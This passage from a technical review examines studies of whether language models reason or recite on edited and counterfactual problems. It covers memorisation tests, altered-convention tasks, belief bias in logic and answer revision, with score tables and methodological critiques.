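where the brackets mean rounding down. The edited version replaces 4 and 2 with 9 and 3, and asks only for the smallest such integer. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini correctly found both solutions, 10 and 13, and then gave both as its answer. It had the skill, but answered the original question, which wasn't in the prompt.

If the 40% estimate is right, memorisation accounts for about 22 of the 56 problems for which o1-mini solved the original or the simple edit but failed the hard edit, which is 8 percentage points, or half of its drop. But the estimate comes from only 20 errors, so the true share could be between about 20% and 64%. The readers also knew the original problems, so they may have seen memory in mistakes that any solver could make. They could test this by mixing in wrong solutions to unrelated problems and having someone classify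 them all without knowing which problems had a published original.

### Showing the old solution first

Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its worked solution in the prompt, as an example, before the edited problem:

| Model | Simple edits alone | Simple edits, original shown | Hard edits alone | Hard edits, original shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 95.0% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
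| GPT-4o | 62.0% | 77.1% | 39.4% | 43.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.4% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 49.5% |

Claude gained 25 points on the simple edits, where the old method works. If it had already remembered the methods and known when to use them, seeing them again should have made little difference. So on many of the problems it failed, Claude more likely couldn't recall the method or didn't recognize that it applied.

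On the hard edits, the old solution could help by supplying relevant mathematics or mislead by suggesting steps that no longer work. With the original problem and solution in the prompt, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had failed before and failed 24 it had solved. Huang and colleagues attribute the new failures to the misleading example. Some would have happened anyway, because o1-mini's answers vary from run to run. A second run without the example would have shown how many. The example helped Claude overall, which solved 57 problems it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved.

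Replacing the original example in the prompt with a random problem from the same subject lowered scores on the hard edits to 76.0% for o1-mini and 40.9% for Claude. On average, the old solution was more useful than an unrelated one, though it may mislead a model on some problems.

### Simple problems that models still fail

Difficulty is a weaker explanation for a drop when the edit makes the problem easier. Yan, Xu and colleagues presented RoR-Bench, a Chinese benchmark built mostly from children's puzzles and brain-teasers, in *Recitation over Reasoning* (April 2025). It has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs that involve images. Each edit changes a few words but requires a completely different solution, so changing only the numbers doesn't qualify.

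In one pair, a boat that travels at 15 km/h in still water sails downstream for 8 hours with a current of 3 km/h. It covers 144 km and returns at 12 km/h in 12 hours. In the edited version, the boat *drifts* downstream for 8 hours, so it covers only 24 km and needs 2 hours to return. The arithmetic is no harder, but OpenAI's o1 still calculated a downstream speed of 18 km/h and answered 12 hours.

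Twelve hours is both the remembered answer and the result of the old method. As with the clinic item, also changing a number would separate the two. If 8 hours became 6, the old method would give 9 hours instead of 12. Yan and colleagues found that o1 detected the difference when the text described the boat as both floating and drifting. It evidently had the skill, but one word wasn't enough to stop it from using the usual method.

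GPT-4o graded the answers, and each score is an average over five runs:

| Model | Originals | Edited items | Edited items, told to read literally | The 32 unsolvable items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% | 3.1% |
| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% | 13.8% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 86.0% | 24.9% | 31.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% | 13.1% |

The 60% loss reported in the abstract is in percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 lost 64 points, which is 74% of its original accuracy. The average loss across all 25 model settings was 52 points. Extended reasoning didn't help Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 25.1% on the edited items with it and 26.8% without it.

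Some of the edited items are more like trick questions. In 32 of the 158, the edit leaves the problem with no solution, for instance by asking which way the smoke from an electric locomotive blows. A few others ask for the price of apples after giving the price of pears. Models did very badly on the unsolvable items, but those items aren't the main reason for the gap. Without them, o1's score on edited items would rise only from 30% to 34%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 23% to 28%.

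A model might also treat an odd condition as a typing error and answer a corrected version of the question. To check this, Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems contained no errors and that they should follow the exact wording. This recovered 11 of the 56 points that o1 had lost, so some of its failures came from how it interpreted the question. The instruction hurt some models' performance. Gemini 2.0 Pro fell from 82% to 44% on the *original* problems, partly because it became too literal. For example, it refused to judge whether a game was fair without a definition of fairness.

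At least one of the edited items is faulty. In the original item, a version of a well-known puzzle, four people take 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to cross a river, at most two can cross together, and they must share one swimming ring. The usual solution sends the ring back and forth and takes 17 minutes. In the edited version, three of the four can swim without the ring, so everyone can cross in 10 minutes, which is the stored answer. But the question still asks how they can all cross *within 17 minutes*. The old schedule does that without breaking any of the new rules, so it is also correct. The grading prompt told GPT-4o not to question the stored answer.

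Selection also explains part of the gap, because the annotators chose originals that leading models could solve. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a loss of more than 50 points. RoR-Bench is therefore stronger evidence than the hard edits in MATH-Perturb that models from early 2025 reuse remembered methods, although it doesn't show how often they do so on problems that aren't famous puzzles.

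When the prompt first showed the original problem and its solution, o1's score on the edited items rose from 29.9% to 38.2%. Adding the instruction to read literally raised it to 49.4%. Like the MATH-Perturb results, this suggests that an old solution does less harm when the model can compare it with the new problem.

### Memorising on purpose

Outsiders usually cannot tell what a commercial model has memorised. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to memorise puzzles and then editing the puzzles. They used Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, and first released the study in October of that year.

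One study used *knights and knaves* puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one puzzle, Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave," and Jacob says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight." The only solution is that Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave. If Oliver's statement is changed to "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knight," the only solution is that both are knights.

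That edit is *problem-level*, because it changes the logic. The editing program replaces a person's whole statement or one part of it, and a solver tries every combination of knights and knaves to check that the new puzzle has exactly one solution, different from the old one. (The edited puzzle in the paper's opening illustration doesn't meet this standard, because Jacob could be a knight or a knave.) *Language-level* edits keep the logic but give the people unusual names, replace "knight" and "knave" with another pair of words, or reorder the statements. The study also classes a role swap, in which knights lie and knaves tell the truth, as language-level.

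Xie and colleagues define a memorisation score as the share of all puzzles that a model solves in their original form but not after an edit:

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{consistency}) = \frac{\text{solved} - \text{solved before and after the edit}}{\text{all puzzles}}.$$

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles but only 60 of those 90 after the edit, its score is 30/100, or 0.30. Luck alone can produce a positive score, as in any test that follows up only the solved items. A model that solves every version of every puzzle half the time would score 0.25 without having memorised anything. If the edited puzzles are no harder than the originals, luck can't push the score above 0.25.

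After training on 1,000 puzzles with eight people, the models scored about 0.5 on those same puzzles. They generally scored lower on puzzles they hadn't trained on, which suggests that they remembered solutions.

Problem-level edits gave higher memorisation scores than most language-level edits. The exception was the role swap, on which accuracy fell almost to zero, probably because it contradicts the usual idea of a knight. Xie and colleagues conclude that the models could still solve a puzzle after it was reworded. But a model that had memorised the answer would also get most reworded puzzles right, since the answer stays the same.

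### Memorising and generalising together

In this study, memorisation and the ability to solve puzzles increased together. As training continued, the models solved more of both the training puzzles and the unseen ones. Their memorisation scores rose, but so did the share of solved training puzzles that they still solved after an edit.

The formula allows both of those last two findings, although they sound contradictory. Suppose a model early in training solves 40% of its training puzzles and fails the edited versions of 70% of those it solved, for a score of 0.28. Later it solves 95% and fails the edited versions of 50% of those, for a score of 0.475. The score rises because the model solves many more of the original puzzles, even though it fails a smaller share of their edited versions.

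Other tests support the idea that the models had learned something general. Training on puzzles with a given number of people usually improved results on puzzles with a different number. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on unseen eight-person puzzles rose from near zero to 52% after training on 10,000 questions and answers without worked solutions. Llama 3 8B improved even when every training answer gave at least one person the wrong role, so it can't have been memorising correct answers, though it may have learned from the roles that were right. GPT-4o mini didn't improve when all the answers were wrong, but could when no more than half were.

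Xie and colleagues found similar results with a different type of logic puzzle. So a model that has memorised a benchmark item may still be able to solve its variants. However, these models were trained on the same puzzles for up to 50 rounds, which is far more deliberate than exposure to a benchmark question on the web.

### Answering without written working

How much a model relies on memory rather than calculation may also depend on whether it writes out its steps. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) tested three models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The models sometimes solved grade-school math problems without writing out any reasoning. The 250 problems come from GSM8K and have translations into ten other languages, so the models may have remembered the answers instead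 of calculating them internally.

To find out, Liu and colleagues selected the problems that each model had solved without writing any steps in at least one of ten attempts. They then changed a single number or paraphrased the text, and gave the model ten more attempts at each version. For the number edits, they counted how often at least one attempt gave the *old* answer. For the paraphrases, they counted how often at least one was correct. These are the English results:

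| Model size | Old answer after number edit, no steps | Old answer after number edit, with steps | Paraphrase solved, no steps | Paraphrase solved, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| 14 billion | 27% | 16% | 86% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |

The models gave the old answer less often in all 11 languages when they wrote out their steps. The largest model's rate fell from 47% to 26% in Japanese and from 37% to 22% in Swahili. Writing out the steps therefore seems to make models less dependent on the original answer, or at least less likely to guess it.

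The actual rate of stale answers is probably much lower than it appears from the table. About 10% of the number edits left the answer unchanged, so some of the "old" answers were correct. Models also had ten attempts at each problem. If every attempt at every problem had a 4% chance of producing the old number, it would appear at least once in ten attempts about a third of the time.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recompute. Their figures for the number edits only partly support this, because they show how often models gave the old answer but not how often they gave the correct new one, and a model that avoids the old answer may still get the new one wrong. The paraphrase results are also hard to interpret, because the selected problems include some that a model had solved only once in ten attempts. Without a second run of the unedited problems, we can't tell how many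 failures came from the new wording.

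## What happens when the new premise contradicts common knowledge?

World knowledge can interfere with a model's answer to an edited item even if the model was never trained on the original, as in the earlier example of a clinic with a 50-minute hour. It can also interfere with logical deduction. Suppose an item states that all pigs are birds and that all birds lay eggs, and asks whether it follows that all pigs lay eggs. It does, but a model might answer "no" because real pigs don't lay eggs.

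Premise edits differ in how they relate to this kind of knowledge:

| Edit | Relation to common knowledge | What a model might fall back on |
|---|---|---|
| Each appointment lasts 25 minutes. | merely different | nothing in particular |
| All pigs are birds. | false in the real world | pigs are mammals |
| The clinic's clock counts 50 minutes to the hour. | overturns a convention | 60-minute hours |

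The 25-minute appointment is *hypothetical*, meaning it could easily be true. The premise about pigs is *anti-factual* because the model has learned that it is false. A convention is neither true nor false, but text that follows it is far more common than text that breaks it.

### Eleven tasks in altered worlds

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the conventions or facts behind 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, chess and music. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2, so the results are dated, but many later researchers have reused the design.

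They write a task as a function $f_w : X \to Y$, which takes an input $x$ and gives the correct output in a world $w$. The *default world* is the set of conditions that most text takes for granted, such as counting in base 10. In base 9, which has no digit 9, the same sum has a different answer:

$$f_{\text{base 10}}(27+15) = 42, \qquad f_{\text{base 9}}(27+15) = 43.$$

In base 9, seven plus five is one nine and three left over, so you write 3 and carry 1. The model's output is $h(f, w, x)$. If the model has a general method for addition, its output should match $f_w$ about as often in one base as in another. In this notation, the 25-minute edit changes $x$, while the 50-minute hour changes $w$.

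Here are five of the tasks, with GPT-4's accuracy when the prompt told it to think step by step:

| Task | Altered world | Default | Altered | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predict what a program prints | lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
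| Complete a set in the card game SET | one rule inverted | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Solve logic problems from FOLIO | premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

Half of the chess openings were legal, so 53.6% is barely better than guessing.

The last column shows how often GPT-4 passed a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer differs between the two worlds. For base 9, the check asks which number comes after a given one, such as 18, where the answer is 20 instead of 19. For the clinic's 50-minute hour, it could ask what the clock shows one minute after 9:49.

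GPT-4 passed 90% of the checks in base 9. If it had also gotten each of the two digits in a sum right 90% of the time, it would have solved about 81% of the sums, twice as many as it did. So overlooking the base can't explain most of the drop. For weaker models, the cause is often unclear even with the check. GPT-3.5 passed only 26% of the checks on lists numbered from 1, so we can't infer much from its 11% score on the programs about whether it could have run them correctly if it had understood the rule.

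### Common worlds are easier

A premise that contradicts common knowledge can still be fairly familiar to a model. GPT-4 solved 60% of sums in base 8 and 74% in base 16, both of which programmers use, compared with 39% in base 9 and 57% in base 11. Familiarity seems to have mattered more than closeness to base 10, since bases 9 and 11 are closer. GPT-4 also placed objects in a room correctly 71% of the time when north and south swapped coordinates, but at most 24% of the time under the other changes of direction. The vertical axis points up in some graphics programs and down in others, so the model's training data will have included both versions.

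Models that did well on a default task usually did well on its altered version, and problems that were harder in the default world tended to be harder in the altered one too. Wu and colleagues conclude that these models both reason and recite, and that ordinary benchmark scores remain informative.

They also see a sign of memorisation in longer sums. From two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% to 83% in base 10 and from 39% to 15% in base 9. But a less reliable method would produce a steep decline as well. An accuracy of 38.6% on two digits corresponds to about 62% per digit, which predicts 15% on four digits without any appeal to memory. (The same calculation fails for base 16, where it predicts 55% and GPT-4 managed 9%.)

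Worked examples closed most of the gap. With 16 in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 88% of the two-digit sums in base 9 and 99.9% in base 8. It could evidently carry out the procedure, but often didn't without examples.

### Were the altered tasks equally hard?

A drop in performance is weaker evidence that a model relies on habits if the altered task is harder for any solver. Wu and colleagues tried to make the original and altered tasks equally difficult, but they doubt that they always succeeded or that an objective measure of difficulty exists. Compared with base 10, base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are longer on average. A musician asked to name a note of a famous melody in an unusual key might recall the melody in its usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step.

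For the altered bases, the researchers kept only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer, so every sum in bases 8 and 9 involves a carry, whereas about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 do not. This difference hardly matters, because GPT-4 got so few base-10 sums wrong that its accuracy on base-10 sums with a carry must have been at least 97%.

The selection of the logic problems matters more, because Wu and colleagues chose 81 problems in which GPT-4 rated every premise true and its rating of the conclusion matched the correct answer. GPT-4 could have gotten every original problem right by repeating that rating, without using the premises. Part of its 16-point drop may therefore come from losing this advantage. In a separate analysis of all 1,204 unedited FOLIO problems, the models were more often right when the correct answer matched their rating of the conclusion.

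### The scrambled alphabet

Researchers have argued most about a letter puzzle. Told that *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, most people change *i j k l* to *i j k m*. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than students on most such puzzles, and concluded that it could reason by analogy. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that the training data contained similar puzzles. They made up an alphabet that begins *x y l k w b f z t* and used steps of two letters instead of one.

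In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a larger comparison of 263 people with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people did well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell sharply on the altered ones. On more complex puzzles, people and models did poorly even with the ordinary alphabet, so the contrast was weaker.

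Altering the alphabet didn't make the simple puzzles much harder for people. The models also usually passed comprehension checks on which letter comes before or after a given one, so they hadn't just ignored the alphabet in the prompt. But they had to answer without writing out their steps, so it's hard to tell which one went wrong.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell, arguing that the models could identify the analogy but couldn't count. In one puzzle with the made-up alphabet, *q a h v* becomes *q a h m*, and the solver must work out that *m* comes two places after *v*. The same step turns *k w b f* into *k w b t*. With the ordinary alphabet, a model can rely on a memorized order.

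When GPT-4 could write and run code, it solved 40 of 60 puzzles with steps of one letter and 30 of 60 with steps of two, about as well as people. It mostly used the code to look up the positions of letters, and did significantly worse without it. A second made-up alphabet gave nearly the same results, so GPT-4 probably hadn't memorised the published puzzles.

This shows that GPT-4 could solve many of the puzzles in an unfamiliar alphabet, but not that counting was the obstacle. The researchers told GPT-4 to give only the answer when it worked without code, whereas with code it could also explain its reasoning at length, and they reran it whenever it declined to answer. Either the code or the written reasoning might have helped, and a test with written reasoning but no code would have separated the two. The best evidence for the counting explanation comes from ten puzzles that extend a sequence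 by a step of two. GPT-4 failed nine of them, and in all nine it assumed the step was one instead of using code to measure it.

Either explanation could account for lower scores on the altered alphabets. But if the familiar order interferes, a reordered alphabet should be harder than unfamiliar symbols, which require the same lookup but have no familiar order. Lewis and Mitchell found sharp drops with the symbols too, so at least part of the difficulty comes from losing a well-known sequence and would remain even without a contradiction.

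### The same puzzles in 2026

In November 2026, Long, Xu and Parhi, in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave the scrambled-alphabet puzzles to five recent models. Each model solved 600 puzzles per step size:

| Model | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
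| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in the earlier study by Webb and colleagues solved 51.5% of the puzzles with steps of two. The test had no ordinary-alphabet version, so no paired drop can be calculated. GPT-5.4 solved 99.2% of the easier puzzles, so its drop on them could be at most 0.8 percentage points. At low reasoning effort it solved 89.3%, so even this model's result depended on how much it reasoned.

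Some of the other models' errors may be reasonable answers. In one type of puzzle, the solver has to replace a letter that breaks the sequence. With steps of two, Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3% of these and GLM-5.3 only 7%. In an earlier study by Webb and colleagues, GPT-4 failed all ten puzzles of this type, but each of its answers followed a different rule that also fitted the example. Long and colleagues accepted only exact matches with the intended answer, so their scores don't distinguish valid alternatives from mistakes.

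### Valid but unbelievable

An argument about pigs and birds can have exactly the same logical form as one about cats and felines, so changing which category belongs to which need not add the lookups that a changed alphabet requires. Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, used this to build CounterLogic, a set of 1,800 logic problems. Half of the conclusions agree with common knowledge and half conflict with it. In each group, half of the conclusions follow from their premises.

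A pair of questions from the study shows what can go wrong. Both state that some aircraft aren't planes:

- If all cars are vehicles, then all aircraft are planes. Are there cars that aren't vehicles?
- If all vehicles are cars, then all aircraft are planes. Are there vehicles that aren't cars?

Both questions have the same logic and the same answer, "yes", but a small DeepSeek model repeatedly answered "no" to the one about cars that aren't vehicles.

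Joishy and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025 on CounterLogic and five other sets of problems. Average accuracy was 72% when the conclusion agreed with common knowledge and 58% when it conflicted, a gap of 14 percentage points. They then tried a method called *Flag & Reason*, in which the model first judges whether the conclusion is factually correct and, in the next turn, decides whether it follows from the premises. This narrowed the reported gap to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4 points.

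Averaging the published results over the 11 models shows how much the gap varied from one set to another:

| Problem set | Gap without flagging | Gap with flagging |
|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 27.3 points | 10.9 points |
| LogicBench | 17.9 | 0.7 |
| FOLIO | 15.4 | 15.5 |
| KNOT, implicit | 13.2 | 11.9 |
| CounterLogic | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| KNOT, explicit | 4.2 | 4.8 |

The right-hand column averages 7.9 points, slightly more than the reported 7. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the syllogisms and LogicBench. On LogicBench, part of the improvement comes from scores falling by almost four points on the believable conclusions. On CounterLogic, the gap was small to begin with.

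The syllogisms and CounterLogic also provide the cleanest comparisons, because their builders decided in advance which conclusions were believable. On the other four sets, the researchers asked the models to judge believability and compared problems that may have differed in many other ways. In the two KNOT sets, conflicting items outnumbered non-conflicting ones by about 15 to 1.

These gaps cover only problems where the conclusion follows from the premises. A model that labeled every believable conclusion valid and every unbelievable one invalid would score 100% on the problems with believable conclusions and 0% on the rest. On problems where the conclusion doesn't follow, those scores would be reversed. The 14 points therefore measure how strongly believability affects a model's answers, not how much overall accuracy it loses when premises are false.

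Longer chains of reasoning didn't widen the gap, which suggests that a conflict with common knowledge doesn't add a new risk of error at every dependent step. But the researchers lengthened the chains only with true statements, so they didn't test chains in which each step adds another false one.

The gap depended heavily on the argument's logical form. It was minimal for arguments of the form "if A then B; A; therefore B" and more than 30 points for "A or B; not A; therefore B". A benchmark that puts false premises mainly into problems with negation will show a larger effect than one that doesn't.

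Models trained to reason at length did better on the syllogisms. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 89.7% whether or not the conclusion was believable, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 87.9% on believable conclusions to 28.0% on unbelievable ones. But o3-mini had gaps of about 15 points between the two on FOLIO and LogicBench.

### Why flagging might help

Joishy and colleagues suggest that judging the conclusion first helps a model separate what it knows from what follows from the premises. Consistent with this, asking for both judgements in one prompt gave no improvement, and the written reasoning relied less on recalled facts after the model had flagged the conclusion. But the separate turn may also have helped more simply, by showing the model that "Is it true?" and "Does it follow?" are different questions. Asking an unrelated question in the first turn would show how much of the improvement comes from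 the extra turn alone.

They also replaced the nouns in some syllogisms with random strings such as "nsjf". Accuracy on these was lower than on syllogisms with believable conclusions and higher than on those with unbelievable ones. So common knowledge helps when it agrees with the logic and hurts when it doesn't. If a benchmark builder changes a true premise into a false one, the resulting drop in accuracy includes both the loss of that help and the harm from the conflict.

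### Defaults and intuitions

Two studies from 2026 test newer models on related problems, although neither edits a premise. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions that people should find easy, divided into 20 categories. One category exploits default assumptions, such as that a surgeon is a man or that a dark scene takes place at night. These questions state nothing false, and the model goes wrong by filling in a detail that the text leaves open.

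Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 51.7% on the default-assumption questions. Extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before answering, raised Claude's score on these questions by 20 points but lowered its score on questions with misleading wording by 20 points. Over the whole test, Claude's score rose by 3 points.

These figures are less reliable than they look because each category has only five questions. Tang reports ten runs per question but also 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs. The scores move in steps of 6.7 points, which fits three runs better. With three runs, a gain of 20 points would be three more correct responses out of 15.

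*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on the results of 40 real policy studies. Some of the findings are what most people would expect, and others are surprising. For example, parents came late *more* often after a daycare centre introduced fines for late pickup. In such cases the surprising answer is true, so a model only has to resist a plausible guess, not accept a false premise.

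When models had to predict a direction, step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by 26.7 points for obvious findings and 13.8 points for counter-intuitive ones. Accuracy on the counter-intuitive findings rose from 70% to 84%. The published totals imply that accuracy on the obvious findings started at about the same level, between 69% and 73%, and ended above 96%. The counter-intuitive findings were therefore harder on average only when the models reasoned step by step.

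That result is odd if reasoning is supposed to overcome intuition, but the sample is too small to support a strong conclusion. The comparison covers 13 obvious findings and 8 counter-intuitive ones, and the models did especially badly on two of the eight, the daycare fines and the effect of gun-carrying laws on crime. The people who classified the findings also agreed only moderately with one another. GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, scored 94.5% on the counter-intuitive cases and 94.3% on all the directional questions, so it showed no sign of an intuition effect.

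### Keeping the conflict out of the measure

The simplest way to measure recomputation alone is to change a premise without contradicting common knowledge, as in the earlier edits to the clinic's appointments and bus. The excess drop should exclude variants tagged as conflicting with common knowledge.

Problems about categories need more care, because almost any edit to "all cats are felines" makes it false. Invented nouns solve this if the builder uses them in the original, the paraphrase and the edited version. Changing "all daxes are wugs" to "no daxes are wugs" doesn't make the premise agree any more or less with common knowledge.

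A researcher who wants to measure the conflict can use the same trick. Changing the clinic's hours to 50 minutes introduces unfamiliar arithmetic along with the strange premise. To separate them, the builder can write another version of the item in which the clinic measures time in "rounds" and "ticks". With 50 ticks to a round, the doctor finishes at round 13, tick 10, by the same calculation that gives 13:10 on the strange clock, but no one has any beliefs about how long a round is. Invented scores show how the comparison works:

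| Units in the item | 60 small units to a large one | 50 small units to a large one | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours and minutes | 95% | 74% | 21 points |
| Rounds and ticks | 93% | 88% | 5 points |

The arithmetic accounts for about 5 points and the conflict with ordinary hours for the other 16. If the researcher had only the top row, all 21 points would look like a failure to recompute.

Among both the "yes" items and the "no" items, common knowledge should point to the correct answer as often as to the wrong one. Otherwise, a model that relies on common knowledge will look better or worse at reasoning than it is.

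Comprehension checks should be in a separate conversation, because the Flag & Reason results show that a question asked before a problem can change how a model handles that problem. Asking a model what the clock shows one minute after 9:49 reminds it of the 50-minute hour, and other models, or the same model on other items, didn't get that reminder.

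## Is revising an earlier answer harder than solving the edited item afresh?

In a revision request, the user edits a premise after the model has answered the original question. Suppose the model's answer was that the doctor's break runs from 11:00 to 11:30, she finishes at 12:30 and she catches the bus. The user then changes the bus's departure time to 12:20. This change undermines only the claim that she catches the bus, so the model should correct that claim and leave the break and finishing times unchanged.

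Truth maintenance systems kept records for revising conclusions when a premise changed. A language model has no such records, but it could ignore its first answer and solve the edited item from the beginning. Revising should therefore be no harder than solving afresh, unless the earlier conversation interferes. Published evidence suggests that it does, at least for small models, though the studies don't isolate the effect of the earlier answer.

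### Three ways to get a revision wrong

Suppose that the model has correctly answered "yes" to the original bus question. It can then go wrong in three ways:

| Error | Edit | Correct answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to revise | Appointments last 25 minutes. | no | yes |
| Needless revision | The bus leaves at 12:50. | yes | no |
| Retreat to "uncertain" | Appointments last 25 minutes. | no | cannot tell |

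A benchmark needs some edits that make "cannot tell" the correct answer and others that don't. Otherwise a model that answers "cannot tell" after every edit could look much better or much worse than it is.

Dhanda measures these errors in DeltaLogic (April 2026). If $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the correct answers before and after the edit, and $\hat y_0$ and $\hat y_1$ are the model's answers, then

$$\text{inertia} = P(\hat y_1 = \hat y_0 \mid y_1 \neq y_0,\ \hat y_0 = y_0),$$

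$$\text{over-flip} = P(\hat y_1 \neq \hat y_0 \mid y_1 = y_0,\ \hat y_0 = y_0).$$

Inertia measures how often the model fails to revise an answer when it should, and over-flip measures how often it revises one needlessly. Both formulas exclude items that the model got wrong at first, because changing a wrong answer isn't needless. The abstention rate is the share of all second answers that are "uncertain", whether correct or not.

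### DeltaLogic's four edits

Dhanda built 100 test cases, called episodes, from FOLIO and from ProofWriter, a set of logic problems that identify the facts supporting each answer. There are four kinds of edit, shown here with clinic examples:

| Edit | Clinic example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support insertion | The length of an appointment was missing, and the user supplies it. | cannot tell | yes |
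| Defeating fact | The user adds that the 12:40 bus is cancelled. | yes | no |
| Support removal | The user withdraws the length of an appointment. | yes | cannot tell |
| Irrelevant addition | The user adds that the waiting room has 14 chairs. | yes | yes |

Four small models took part, each on 20 or 30 of the episodes:

| Model | Episodes | First answer right | Second answer right | Inertia | Over-flip | Abstention |
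|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30 | 30.0% | 40.0% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30 | 66.7% | 46.7% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20 | 65.0% | 45.0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 20 | 95.0% | 85.0% | 20% | 10% | 35% |

Qwen3-1.7B kept 60% of the answers it should have changed. It was right every time an edit added support and wrong every time an edit removed support or introduced a defeating fact. Dhanda's explanation is that a model can react to a new premise that points directly to the answer, but has to work out what no longer follows when an edit removes or defeats support.

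The failures on support removal have a simpler explanation than trouble with revision. The correct second answer is always "uncertain", which Qwen3-1.7B never gave after an edit, so it was bound to fail all of these episodes even if it detected every change. It might have failed them just as badly if it had been given only the edited premises. The failures on defeating facts are better evidence of trouble with revision, because the new answer there is presumably "false" in most cases, and there is no obvious reason the model would avoid that answer.

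Qwen3-0.6B's results show why the abstention rate matters. The model answered "uncertain" after every edit, so it got all the support removals right and made no needless revisions, but there was no sign that it followed the edits.

The samples are very small. Phi-4-mini's fall from 95% to 85% is a difference of two answers. Its 66.7% on support removal could mean two right out of three, since there were only 20 episodes. The inertia and over-flip rates are hard to interpret because Phi-4-mini's figures don't fit the formulas. No split of its 19 correct first answers gives exactly 20% and 10%. The figures do fit if the rates cover all episodes, ten where the correct answer changed and ten where it didn't. In that case, a model that wrongly said "true" at first and correctly said "true" after the edit would count as inert.

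None of the models wrote out any reasoning in Dhanda's test. Dhanda took as each model's answer the label ("True", "False" or "Uncertain") to which it assigned the highest probability as the next word. Qwen3-4B did far better on the ordering puzzles that Thatikonda and colleagues edited, where it could write out long solutions.

It is unclear whether revision is harder, mainly because no model received the edited premises on their own. Qwen3-1.7B's 20-point fall may have occurred because the model had already answered once, or because the edited items were harder to begin with.

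### A comparison that would settle it

To separate these explanations, a researcher could give the same edited items to the same model in three forms. The scores are invented:

| Form | What the model sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | the edited item alone | 90% |
| Correction | the original item, then the change | 86% |
| Revision | the original item, the model's own answer, then the change | 78% |

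Here the old premise lowers accuracy by 4 points, and the earlier answer lowers it by another 8. The model should be allowed the same amount of written reasoning in each form, and the researcher should keep the families that the model first got wrong, to avoid selection bias. A further version could replace the model's first answer with only "12:30, yes". If accuracy recovered, the written-out working would be the likely cause of the additional drop.

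Removing earlier answers from a conversation is a realistic option in practice as well as an experimental control. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compares full conversations with shortened ones and reports that response quality often holds up with as little as a tenth of the context.

The closest published test is in *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which replaced key conditions in mathematics problems with wrong values. The model answered the corrupted problem, and the user then corrected the conditions one turn at a time. Accuracy was about 10% lower on average in these conversations than when the model received the complete, correct problem in a single message.

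That does compare revising with solving afresh, but it combines the first and last rows of the table. The conversations contain the old values as well as the old answers, and they spread the corrections over several turns. Any of these could explain the average loss of 10%.

When the models had eight attempts, the chance of at least one success was only about 2% lower in conversations. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could still solve the problems but that the conversation led them into errors. The small drop is weak support for this, because allowing eight attempts hides most differences in single-attempt accuracy. A model that solves a problem 80% of the time and one that solves it 90% of the time are both almost certain to succeed at least once in eight independent tries.

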